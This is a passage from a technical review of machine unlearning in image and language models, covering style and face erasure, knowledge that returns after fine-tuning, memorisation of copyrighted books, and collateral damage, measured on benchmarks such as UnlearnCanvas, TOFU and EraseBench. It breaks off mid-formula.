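On UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark that Cywiński and Deja also used, SurgUn stopped Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing the target style in 97.8 percent of cases and kept other styles in 90.3 percent. But SurgUn is based on the psychological theory of retroactive interference. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as an old association becoming harder to retrieve without being erased. If the analogy holds, SurgUn should make the model avoid the style without destroying what it learned.

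They argue that erasure does more than break the model's link to an artist's name. In their sample pictures, a model that had lost Edvard Munch's style no longer reproduced *The Scream*, although they had not targeted that painting. This would mean that removing a style can also remove stored works. But the prompt for the painting included Munch's name, so a broken link to the name could also explain the result.

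What an edited model draws in place of an erased concept might help show whether the model still retains that concept, but the two studies interpret it in opposite ways. Lu and colleagues expected a destructive method to settle on one nearby substitute, and found that gradient ascent and task vectors often did so, while ESD produced more varied pictures. Ranjan and colleagues argue that a single substitute makes the erased concept easy to recover, and they consider it a strength of SurgUn that its pictures spread over about 30 categories. They also found that ESD's pictures tended to fall into one or two categories, contrary to Lu and colleagues' observation. The studies used different concepts and measures of variety, which may explain the disagreement, but for now the substitute is a poor guide to whether the model retains the original concept.

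Direct recovery tests would be more informative. Ranjan and colleagues ran one with adversarial prompts, but only for nudity and violence. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompts recovered nudity in 17 to 19 percent of cases after erasure with SurgUn and in 20 to 36 percent after erasure with ESD. Their other experiments included cartoon characters such as Mickey Mouse, but not real people's faces, so SurgUn's resistance to recovery is unproven for both styles and likenesses.

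### What further training brings back

People often fine-tune the image models they download, which can unintentionally restore an erased concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that after light fine-tuning, models again produced images of high visual quality showing objects that had been erased with UCE and ESD. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on other concepts revived the erased one with every method they examined.

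A more recent experiment suggests that erased styles may be less likely to return by accident. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods, then fine-tuned each edited model, in three common ways, to draw a particular dog from four photographs. With ordinary prompts, the style's recovery rate rose from 2 percent to between 6 and 10 percent in models edited with ESD, and to at most 6 percent in those edited with UCE. The rate for guns rose more, from 2 to 24 percent with ESD after one kind of fine-tuning.

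This result may differ from George and colleagues' because of the training material. They began with concepts close to the erased one and moved gradually further away, whereas a photograph of a dog has almost nothing in common with a Van Gogh. Ordinary prompts also reveal less of the change than adversarial ones. The success rate of one adversarial test against ESD rose from 26 to 58 percent after one kind of fine-tuning, although it barely changed after the other two.

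Li, Xiong and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads, small units within the attention layers. Some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning, but if an erasure has altered them, later training tends to move them back towards their original behaviour. The researchers' method, SHACE, therefore makes the erasure without changing the 30 most stable heads. After fine-tuning, Van Gogh's style appeared in 0 to 6 percent of SHACE's pictures, much the same as with UCE, but SHACE resisted adversarial prompts somewhat better.

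Deliberate retraining is far more effective. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a small adapter on Van Gogh-style pictures made by the unedited model, then attached it to models from which six methods had erased his style. After 100 training steps, a classifier found the style in at least 81 percent of the pictures for five of the six methods. For the sixth, AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to withstand adversarial prompts, the figure was 27.5 percent. The test was lenient, because it counted the style as present if it was among the classifier's top ten predictions.

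CeFlune did worst after retraining, with the style returning in every picture, even though it had the lowest average recovery rate in the researchers' five tests without retraining. A method that resists unusual inputs can evidently still fail when the model is trained again.

This quick return does not prove that the style had remained in the weights, since Blank Canvas learned new styles from far fewer pictures than the 2,000 that Li, Liu and colleagues used. To tell whether the model recovered the style or learned it anew, researchers would have to give the same training to a model never trained on Van Gogh and compare the speeds, as Shilov and colleagues did for biology in language models. A style's return after training on unrelated pictures is better evidence that some of it remained, because a model can't learn anyone's brushwork from four photographs of a dog.

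The distinction matters less to someone who wants a style kept out of circulation, because retraining can bring the style back either way. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and other methods that edit weights offer no general guarantee against this. Retraining on a folder of photographs can presumably bring back an erased face too, but neither team erased a person before fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift from a model but did not train it further, so it is unknown how easily her face would return.

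## What language models keep of an author

When an erased style returns to an image model after further training, it is often unclear whether the model recovered the style or learned it again. Researchers can tell the two apart more easily in language models, because they can train a model on some facts and test it on others. This makes it clearer whether a model can forget a person. Other experiments test whether teaching a model to write like an author also makes it reproduce the author's books.

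### How to train a model to forget

Most unlearning methods for language models need a *forget set*, such as questions and answers about a novelist, and a *retain set* of text on which the model should behave as before. As in the removal of faces, training balances a loss for each set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary next-token objective, and methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common choices of forget loss.

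The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. It minimises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(x)$ over the forget set, where $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a text $x$. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the probability of a text long after the model has stopped producing it, which can damage the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. With $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, its loss is

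$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's new probability divided by its original one. At the start, $r = 1$ and the factor is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the factor drops to 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely, so training almost stops.

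RMU instead pushes the activations $h$ for the forget set towards a fixed random vector $u$ by minimising $\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2$, where $c$ is a constant. Later layers then receive noise in place of the usual signal.

None of these losses refers to a person. Training with a forget set of questions about a novelist's life does not target her prose, but if the set contains her novels, training makes her sentences, plots and style less likely all at once.

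### Invented authors and famous people

The benchmark TOFU uses fictitious authors so that researchers can compare a model made to forget them with one that never learned about them. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TOFU as a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 such authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on the full set, then try to make it forget some of the authors, typically 5 or 10 percent. They fine-tune another copy only on the remaining authors and use it as the reference.

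This precision makes TOFU less realistic. Each invented author appears in only 20 questions, which the model learns in a short round of fine-tuning. These authors have no reviewers who quote them or admirers who imitate them. The questions cover facts about the authors and their books, so TOFU measures stored facts and not style.

RWKU, a benchmark from 2024, instead uses 200 real famous people whom models already know from *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text. It supplies the name of the person to remove but no forget set. This is closer to a real request, since nobody has a list of every passage from which a model learned about Stephen King. But because these people were already in the pretraining data, there is no model trained without them for comparison.

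### Facts that return

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a test of whether removed facts are still in a model's weights. They split the facts to be removed into two parts that reveal as little as possible about each other, and had the model unlearn both. They then retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. Learning the year of one historical event doesn't teach a model the year of an unrelated one, so if the model also recovers the second part, it must have kept those facts. Xiao and colleagues cite a recovery rate of 88 percent from that study.

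They repeated the test on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, using the dates of twentieth-century events. The model originally answered 68.4 percent of the questions correctly. RMU reduced this to 33.0 percent, but training on the other dates brought it back to 64.3 percent.

TOFU allows an even more direct check, because researchers can give the same further training to the model that never saw the removed authors. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, did this with a version of Llama 3.2 that has about a billion weights. The table shows how much of the removed answers they could still extract, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate score for the model's usefulness on everything else. FRP is their own method:

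| Model | After unlearning | After training on kept authors | After training on kept and removed authors | Usefulness after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the removed authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| FRP | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
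| FRP, milder version | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The further training taught the never-trained model almost nothing about the removed authors. The same training raised RMU's score from 0.105 to 0.742, so most of the knowledge about those authors must have survived the unlearning. A model with about three times as many weights showed the same pattern.

Training on the kept authors alone raised RMU's score to 0.412, although the training data contained nothing about the removed authors. A likely explanation is that RMU had disrupted the model's general ability to answer questions about authors, and training on any authors repaired it. A company that removes one novelist and later updates its model with material about other novelists could therefore accidentally restore the model's ability to answer questions about her.

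### Answers that remain inside the model

A model's activations can also contain an answer that the model never outputs. The model computes next-token probabilities from the score $\langle h, u_v \rangle$ of each token $v$. Suppose there is a direction $d$ for which $\langle d, u_v \rangle = 2$ for every token. Adding $d$ to $h$ raises every score by 2, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by $e^2$. The probabilities don't change, so nobody can recover information stored along $d$ from that step's output.

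Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved a general version of this. Output leakage can be zero while the activations hold any amount of information about the answer, because the two depend on different parts of the network. To test whether unlearning leaves such hidden knowledge in practice, they trained a new final step, or probe, on the activations of each layer. They used 80 percent of the forget set for training and tested the probe on the rest.

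On TOFU, almost every unlearning method left more of the answers readable in the model's activations than in its output. Another test used BBC news, including a question about the year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe a few layers earlier still gave the correct year, 2005.

A probe that has seen most of the forget set may guess some of the rest, especially when the answer is a recent year. Running the same probe on TOFU's never-trained model would show how much guessing contributes. Even so, the result fits the relearning tests, since further training should easily reconnect an answer to the output if it is still in the activations.

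Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that a model may still give a removed answer if someone asks often enough. On TOFU, their score for leakage over 64 sampled answers fell from 84.3 before unlearning to 75.9 after NPO. Users can press a button to get another answer, so testing one answer per question makes unlearning look more successful than it is.

### Where an edit has to act

Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning depends more on which weights move than on how far they move from their original values, though too little movement is one proposed explanation for weak unlearning. Further training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input. If an input is active for the removed authors and inactive for everyone else, training on other people won't change its weights, so an edit to those weights should last.

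They turn this into a score that needs no further training to compute. For a weight $W_{ij}$ whose input has typical activity $x_j^f$ on the forget set and $x_j^r$ on the retain set, they define its importance to each as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}$$

The score is $\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$, where $D$ lists the squared change that unlearning made to each weight. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers are large in the same places.

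In an example with two weights of size 1, the first weight's input has activity 4 on the novelist and 1 on other people, and the second weight's input has the reverse. Then $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. An edit that changes only the first weight has $D = (1, 0)$ and scores about 0.94. An edit that changes both equally scores 0. A tenfold change to the second weight alone moves the model much further, but scores $-0.94$.

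Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of $-0.78$ with how much knowledge returned, compared with $-0.36$ for distance. Excluding the models edited with the paper's own method, the correlations were $-0.74$ and $-0.10$. The score mainly separates selective edits from diffuse ones, and is little help in predicting which of two diffuse methods will let less knowledge return. The argument behind it is also weaker when someone trains the model on the removed person again, because this activates inputs that training on other people does not.

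### Current defences

Chen and colleagues' method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), follows the same principle and sets the selected weights to zero. It came closest to the never-trained model in the table, but it reduced the model's usefulness by about a third. The milder version preserved more of that usefulness but gave less protection.

Xiao and colleagues look at activations rather than weights. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and ordinary unlearning mostly changes those. Many texts share these directions, so training on related material soon restores them. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change that $T$ steps of further training undo along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is

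$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

When a dominant direction has recovered by 99 percent, a direction with a hundredth of its variance has recovered by only about 4.5 percent. The method therefore removes the dominant directions before computing the forget loss, which shifts the unlearning towards the other directions.

This helped only modestly when added to RMU. It worked much better when combined with an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates and a loss that makes a layer's output as unlike its original output as possible. With all three, accuracy on the historical dates fell from 68.4 to 25.9 percent and rose to only 30.9 percent after training on the other dates. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only slightly, from 65.1 to 63.8 percent.

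Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the model against their own probes, so that unlearning also had to make the answers hard to read from the activations. On the news articles, this reduced the share of text that came back verbatim after relearning, scoring 26.8 against 39.5 for the next best method. On TOFU, it did no better than NPO after relearning, and its leakage over 64 answers was still 73.7.

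These methods have not been compared on the same test, so they can't be ranked. They were tested on dates, news, hazardous knowledge and invented biographies, which have right answers, unlike a novelist's sentence rhythm. A method that removes her year of birth from a model may have no effect on the model's ability to write in her style.

Nullify leaves the model's weights unchanged. It compares the activations at the end of a question and its memorised answer with those at the end of the same question followed by "I don't know". When a prompt concerns a removed author, it shifts the activations away from those for the memorised answer and towards those for "I don't know". A mathematical constraint keeps the shift close to zero for questions about everyone else. Zhai and colleagues report that Nullify matched or beat earlier methods on TOFU, but running the model without it restores the removed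 information. Even full retraining is not always safe, since Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, recovered removed text by comparing a retrained model with its predecessor.

### Teaching a model thirty authors' styles

Removing facts about authors is hard, but adding an author's style is cheap and works well. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the judges were 28 expert writers, who came to prefer the fine-tuned imitations, and 516 college-educated general readers. They made 10,920 comparisons in all.

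The paper reports odds ratios, which convert into the chance that a reader picked the model's excerpt over a trained writer's:

| Readers and question | Prompting only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

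Before fine-tuning, general readers had no clear preference on style but already liked the model's writing better. They agreed with one another much less than the experts did, so their verdicts are better evidence of what people enjoy than of how exact an imitation is. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the prompting test used three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuning test used only GPT-4o and 30 living authors.

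Part of the explanation seems to be that the fine-tuned model writes fewer stock phrases, which leaves more room for a particular author's style. An automatic detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of experts' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

After fine-tuning, readers chose the model's excerpt on style more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors, and the median author's model won 83 percent of its comparisons. For one author, however, readers chose the model on style less often after fine-tuning than before.

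In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Paramveer Dhillon, one of the study's researchers, names Tony Tulathimutte as a writer whose style the model still struggled to match. He gives two reasons. Tulathimutte has published only two books, which leaves little to train on, and his prose relies on transgressive humour, internet slang and abrupt changes of tone. The second reason is more convincing, because the study found no relation between the amount of training text and readers' preferences. The fine-tuned model did have some success with Tulathimutte's style, and is praised in the paper for picking up his ribald vocabulary.

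A fine-tuned model's imitation of Junot Díaz shows how closely a style can be tied to an author's material. Three experts preferred it to a human's version and praised its Spanish slang and gossipy energy. It also mentions "fukú", the curse that runs through his novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. The passage it was imitating doesn't mention the curse, so the model had learned one of Díaz's recurring ideas along with his way of telling a story.

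The study can't show how often such a model copies whole sentences, because the researchers regenerated any excerpt that repeated text from the original passage before showing it to readers.

### Measuring how much of a book comes back

Two of the same researchers then joined a study that looked for copying. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. As in the earlier study, they fine-tuned the models on pairs of summaries and passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and collected 100 attempts at each passage.

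Their measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book inside at least one matching run}}{\text{all words of the book}}$$

If one attempt to reproduce a 1,000-word book matches words 101 to 112 and another matches words 109 to 116, together they cover 16 different words, or 1.6 percent of the book. If a third attempt matches nine words in a row but five of them were already in the summary, removing those five leaves a run of four, which is too short to count.

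Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36 percent, and its longest verbatim run was 26 words. This is no sign of memorisation, because common phrases alone produced 11.10 percent coverage when the researchers scored the fine-tuned models' attempts at one book against an unrelated book.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on an author's other books and tested them on one they had held back. Coverage averaged 35.24 percent over 30 books by 15 authors. To rule out the possibility that the models had mastered each author's style and were guessing many of her phrases, the researchers trained them only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Coverage did not fall, averaging 48.54 percent across the three models.

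The higher figure may be due to the choice of books rather than any advantage of Murakami's prose over the author's own. The second group included *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *The Da Vinci Code*, and coverage was generally higher for popular books, which probably appear more often in training data.

Coverage can also suggest more copying than there was. In the Murakami experiment, about 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Those longer runs made up roughly 3 percent of the text of an average book. But GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and some runs in the study exceeded 460 words. A model could not produce such long runs by chance, however well it imitated Murakami.

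Passages whose summaries shared more words with the original were hardly more likely to be reproduced. The correlation was below 0.1 by every measure the researchers tried. This suggests that the summaries didn't give the text away, even though they were detailed and about half as long as the passages.

### Why other people's books came back

Since the fine-tuning data contained no text from the recovered books, the models must have stored that text during pretraining. Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 model both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, so coverage can be compared across the stages. Before assistant training, the model reached coverage of up to 92.0 percent. Assistant training reduced coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Assistant training had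 made the books harder to recover but had not removed them. The model even produced text from two French novels after fine-tuning on Murakami in English.

Training on authors other than Murakami gave similar results. This held for five randomly chosen pairs of authors, one for training and one for testing, and for models trained on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels and tested on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on machine-written stories had little effect on recall of Atwood's book and produced almost no long runs of its text.

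Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning revives memorised text when the training material was itself part of pretraining. They compare Woolf's novels, which almost certainly were, with new synthetic stories, which were not. Their explanation is plausible, but the stories are also simple and unliterary, unlike Woolf's novels, and the comparison covers a single book. Training on good fiction that no model had seen would test whether the difference comes from pretraining or from the kind of writing.

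About 40 percent of the stretches longer than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced came from a different passage of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different summaries. These passages tended to resemble the requested ones in meaning. A customer who invents a new plot and wants only an author's style could therefore receive some of the author's real sentences without knowing it.

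Copied sentences carry a legal risk that a borrowed style alone does not. In 2025, two American courts treated training on books as fair use in cases with no evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books. Google's output filter caught some of the copying in this study, and Gemini returned an empty answer that named the book. Liu and colleagues point out that Google has to keep a copy of the text for comparison to do this.

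### Style without the stored books

The findings are discouraging but not conclusive for anyone who wants a model to write like a novelist without containing her novels. Style training reactivated text that was already in the weights. All the models had probably been trained on the full text of the test books, since 80 of the 81 were in pirate collections that AI developers are known to have used. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model must store an author's works to learn her style.

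The prompts also named each book's author, which may have helped retrieve the text. Training with a meaningless code word in place of the author's name, and leaving the name out of the prompts, would show how much of the recall depends on the link between the name and the text.

For a decisive test, researchers would take a language model pretrained without the novelist's books, teach it her style from a few chapters, and then check whether it had learned her style and whether it could reproduce text from her other novels. Ren and colleagues did something similar for painters with an image model trained almost entirely on photographs. Unlearning can't yet produce such a language model, because further training revives too much of what current methods remove. Training on the synthetic stories was slightly encouraging, because it taught the models to turn a summary into a story without bringing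 back much of Atwood's novel, but it didn't teach them any author's style.

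## What else is lost when one person is removed

Forget-Retain Pruning made a language model forget invented authors but considerably weakened its other abilities. Researchers can examine such losses in more detail in image models, because they can prompt an edited model for other painters' styles, other faces and everyday scenes, and check each separately.

Erasing Van Gogh from an image model may make it worse at imitating Cézanne, whose work resembles Van Gogh's. It may also make the model worse at paintings in general, or lower the quality of everything it generates, including images unrelated to painting. Removing a celebrity carries the same risks for people who look similar, for human faces in general and for all other images.

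### What the usual measures miss

To check whether an edit has damaged similar people or styles, researchers usually run a classifier on the edited model's pictures and count how many it labels correctly. But a classifier may still label a poor imitation of Cézanne as Cézanne if no other label fits better. Face-recognition networks measure likeness on a finer scale, as in the tests of Counterfactual Feature Steering, but they measure only the face and give no score when they don't detect one.

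CLIP scores work for any subject without a special classifier, but they measure style only roughly. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) used CLIP scores to compare artists because they had no reliable detector for artistic style.

FID compares two whole sets of pictures. A network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score depends on the features' averages and how they vary. For a single feature with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

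$$(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before editing, and the edit raises it by 5 in every picture it spoils. FID is 25 if the edit spoils every picture, but only about 0.016 if it spoils one in a hundred. An edit could therefore ruin every Post-Impressionist painting and hardly change the FID for everyday captions, because few of them ask for such a painting.

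FID also depends on what researchers compare the pictures with. Comparing them with real photographs measures realism, and even an unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores about 13. If researchers instead use the unedited model's own pictures, FID measures how much the edit changed the output, so an unedited model scores zero.

According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), early evaluations often used a few direct prompts for the erased concept and rough measures of general quality. Newer evaluations increasingly test closely related concepts and prompts that combine several concepts.

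### Crossing styles with objects

*UnlearnCanvas*, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, is a benchmark that scores damage to styles and damage to objects separately. They took 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used an online photo editor to redraw each one in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. Later tests, such as those by Kim and colleagues, use 50 of the styles.

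Every style appears on every object, so a classifier can score a dog in Crayon style once for the dog and once for the crayon. After researchers erase the Van Gogh style, the crayon score shows whether other styles survived and the dog score whether objects did. ESD and UCE removed styles about equally well, but UCE did far more damage. Four other early methods show how varied the side effects can be:

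| Method | Target style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| EraseDiff | 92.4% | 73.9% | 98.9% |
| Scissorhands | 95.8% | 80.4% | 43.3% |

With six of the nine methods in the study, removing a style harmed the model's ability to generate objects more than its ability to generate other styles. There is no obvious reason why removing a painting style should affect how a model draws a dog, so much of this damage probably came from the methods themselves and not from features that the style shared with its neighbours.

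Newer methods have mostly overcome this problem. SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja, removed styles with little damage, and *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains its autoencoder with labels, matches or slightly improves on it. Cassano and colleagues combined their replacement method with another autoencoder, G-SAE. The combination removed 94.0 percent of target objects and kept 96.1 percent of other objects and 95.9 percent of styles.

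An edited model can score high accuracy even if its pictures of the remaining subjects have changed. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that SalUn had the best average accuracy in its comparison, at 92.8 percent, but argues for a stricter standard, under which a request for a dog should give nearly the same picture as before the edit, not just one that a classifier accepts as a dog.

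Zhang and colleagues also tried the harder task of removing a single combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed 91.4 percent of the targeted combinations, but kept the style on other objects only 4.9 percent of the time and the object in other styles only 14.7 percent. SalUn kept the style and the object more often, 62.5 and 70.9 percent of the time, but removed only 42.2 percent of the targets. Kim and colleagues' labelled autoencoder has since done much better. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026), published in October, presents another method for separating objects from styles and also tests it on the larger image model SDXL.

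Losses can also accumulate when removal requests arrive one at a time. Zhang and colleagues had each method erase six styles in succession. After the second request, UCE's average accuracy on what it was supposed to keep fell from 81.4 to 29.4 percent. With some methods, later requests also brought back styles that had been removed earlier.

### Ten celebrities and ten painters

The UnlearnCanvas styles come from a photo editor, so they are only a rough guide to real artists' styles. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods for removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The concepts included ten celebrities, such as Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise, and ten artists' styles, such as those of Monet and Frida Kahlo, as well as cartoon characters and unsafe content.

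For each target, a language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts to check whether the person or style still appeared. To look for side effects, the researchers found the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target and had the edited model draw each one ten times. The table shows how often each kind of picture contained what it was supposed to depict:

| Method | Erased celebrity | Words near the celebrity | Erased style | Words near the artist |
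|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8% | 48.2% | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| Concept ablation | 2.2% | 42.9% | 41.3% | 67.6% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.1% | 36.3% | 69.6% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 24.1% | 19.6% | 46.9% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% | 38.4% |
| Receler | 0.8% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 33.7% |

Celebrities were easier to remove cleanly than artists' styles. Concept ablation almost eliminated celebrities and kept 89 percent of the model's original success with nearby words. For artists, UCE barely reduced the model's success with nearby words but left the style in more than a third of the pictures. Only ESD and Receler, which trains a small added module against adversarial prompts, left the style in fewer than 10 percent of the pictures, and both reduced the model's success with nearby words by at least 45 percent.

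The table's celebrity and style results are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers used a specialised detector for celebrities and a general vision-language model for styles. The detector is reportedly 98 percent accurate, while the vision-language model recognised the right style in 82.5 percent of test pictures.

FID can be misleading on its own. After MACE removed a celebrity, the edited model's average FID on everyday captions was 13.0, slightly better than the unedited model's 13.2, but its success with nearby words had fallen by half.

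Some of the losses are unexpected. After UCE removed Van Gogh, the model drew a recognisable Renoir as often as before, but its success with "Darwin" and "Woolf" fell from nine pictures in ten to four. Neither was a painter, so the damage may come from the way the text encoder represents famous names. Damage can also spread through visual features. When ESD removed the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, the model's success with bananas fell from eight pictures in ten to two, and when MACE removed Pikachu, the bananas were the wrong colour.

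### Artists who resemble the one removed

Dictionary words are an indirect way to find an artist's neighbours. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, chose them deliberately for a benchmark called EraseBench. They erased 15 artists from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and asked each edited model for artists with similar styles. In a parallel test, they erased ten kinds of object, such as cats, and asked for similar ones, such as tigers. CLIP served as the classifier:

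| Method | Erased artist recognised | Similar artists recognised | Similar objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 72.3% | 69.0% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% | 66.4% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% | 65.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% | 65.4% |

The more thoroughly a method erased an artist, the fewer similar artists the model could still imitate. This pattern didn't hold for objects, where four of the five methods preserved about the same share of similar ones. All five methods damaged similar artists more than similar objects. In one example, removing Degas visibly changed the model's imitations of Mary Cassatt, a fellow Impressionist.

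Even UCE does some damage that its good scores don't show. After it erased cats, an automatic rating of how free images were from visual flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4, although CLIP still recognised most of the similar objects in the wider test. Eleven people who compared pictures of objects that were supposed to stay also preferred the quality of the unedited model's pictures to that of UCE's. The researchers didn't use the automatic rating for paintings because its developers hadn't trained it to judge artistic style.

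Amara and colleagues found that adding close neighbours to the list of things to preserve helped only partly. As they added animals such as tigers and panthers, the model drew those animals better, but the erased cat gradually came back. The same difficulty arose in the two-dimensional example with neighbouring painters.

### Choosing what replaces the person

Another way to limit the damage is to choose a better anchor. Bui and colleagues first mapped which concepts an erasure affects. They chose 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments, and generated 500 pictures of each. If $G_0(j)$ is the share of pictures of object $j$ that a classifier recognises before editing, and $G_e(j)$ the share after the removal of object $e$, the damage is

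$$\Delta(e, j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

Most of the damage was to objects similar to the one removed. Removing the English springer, a breed of dog, hurt other breeds but barely affected vehicles. Removing one object could also hurt a second more than removing the second hurt the first.

The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells. The original model drew these recognisably only about 60 percent of the time, and every removal the researchers tried, including those of Taylor Swift and Van Gogh, made the results worse. If artists follow the same pattern, removing a famous painter could harm the model's imitation of an obscure one whose work is quite different.

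The researchers then redirected each target to seven different anchors. A synonym did the least damage but hardly removed anything. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A close relative, such as another breed of spaniel for the English springer, worked best.

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such an anchor automatically. With $\epsilon_\theta$ for the original model's noise prediction and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ for the edited model's, it alternates between adjusting the weights and choosing the anchor $a$ for the target $c$:

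$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{a} \; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c) - \epsilon_\theta(a) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(a) - \epsilon_\theta(a) \rVert^2$$

The search picks an anchor that makes both terms large. This rules out synonyms, which would make the first term small. The second term is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, usually ones closely related to the target. Training then reduces both terms, which redirects the target and repairs the disturbed concept.

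When Bui and colleagues used their method, AGE, to erase five of ten kinds of object at once, the model still drew the other five recognisably 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent before editing and 55.2 percent with the next best method. The results for five artists were less clear. By CLIP score, AGE preserved the other artists slightly better than that method (30.45 against 30.13) but removed the target less thoroughly (22.44 against 21.57, where lower is better).

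When the target is a person, the closest anchor may also be a person. The nearest match for one living illustrator may be another, whose work would then be imitated in pictures requested in the first illustrator's style. Using a whole movement as the anchor would be less personal, but when Amara and colleagues redirected Van Gogh to Post-Impressionism, the model still drew related concepts poorly.

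### Separating one face from faces in general

An edit may harm similar people because it removes features that they share with the target. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, address this with a method called CARE, published in July. It builds on AdaVD, a 2025 method that changes the cross-attention values while the model generates a picture and leaves the weights alone. If $t$ is the value vector for the person to remove, AdaVD changes each value $v$ in the prompt to

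$$v - \delta\,\frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t$$

The gate $\delta$ is close to zero when $v$ and $t$ are dissimilar. But the vector for Bruce Lee contains information about faces in general as well as about his own, and AdaVD subtracts both.

CARE therefore records the values of a few reference concepts that should stay, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $M$ for their number, it replaces $t$ in the subtraction with

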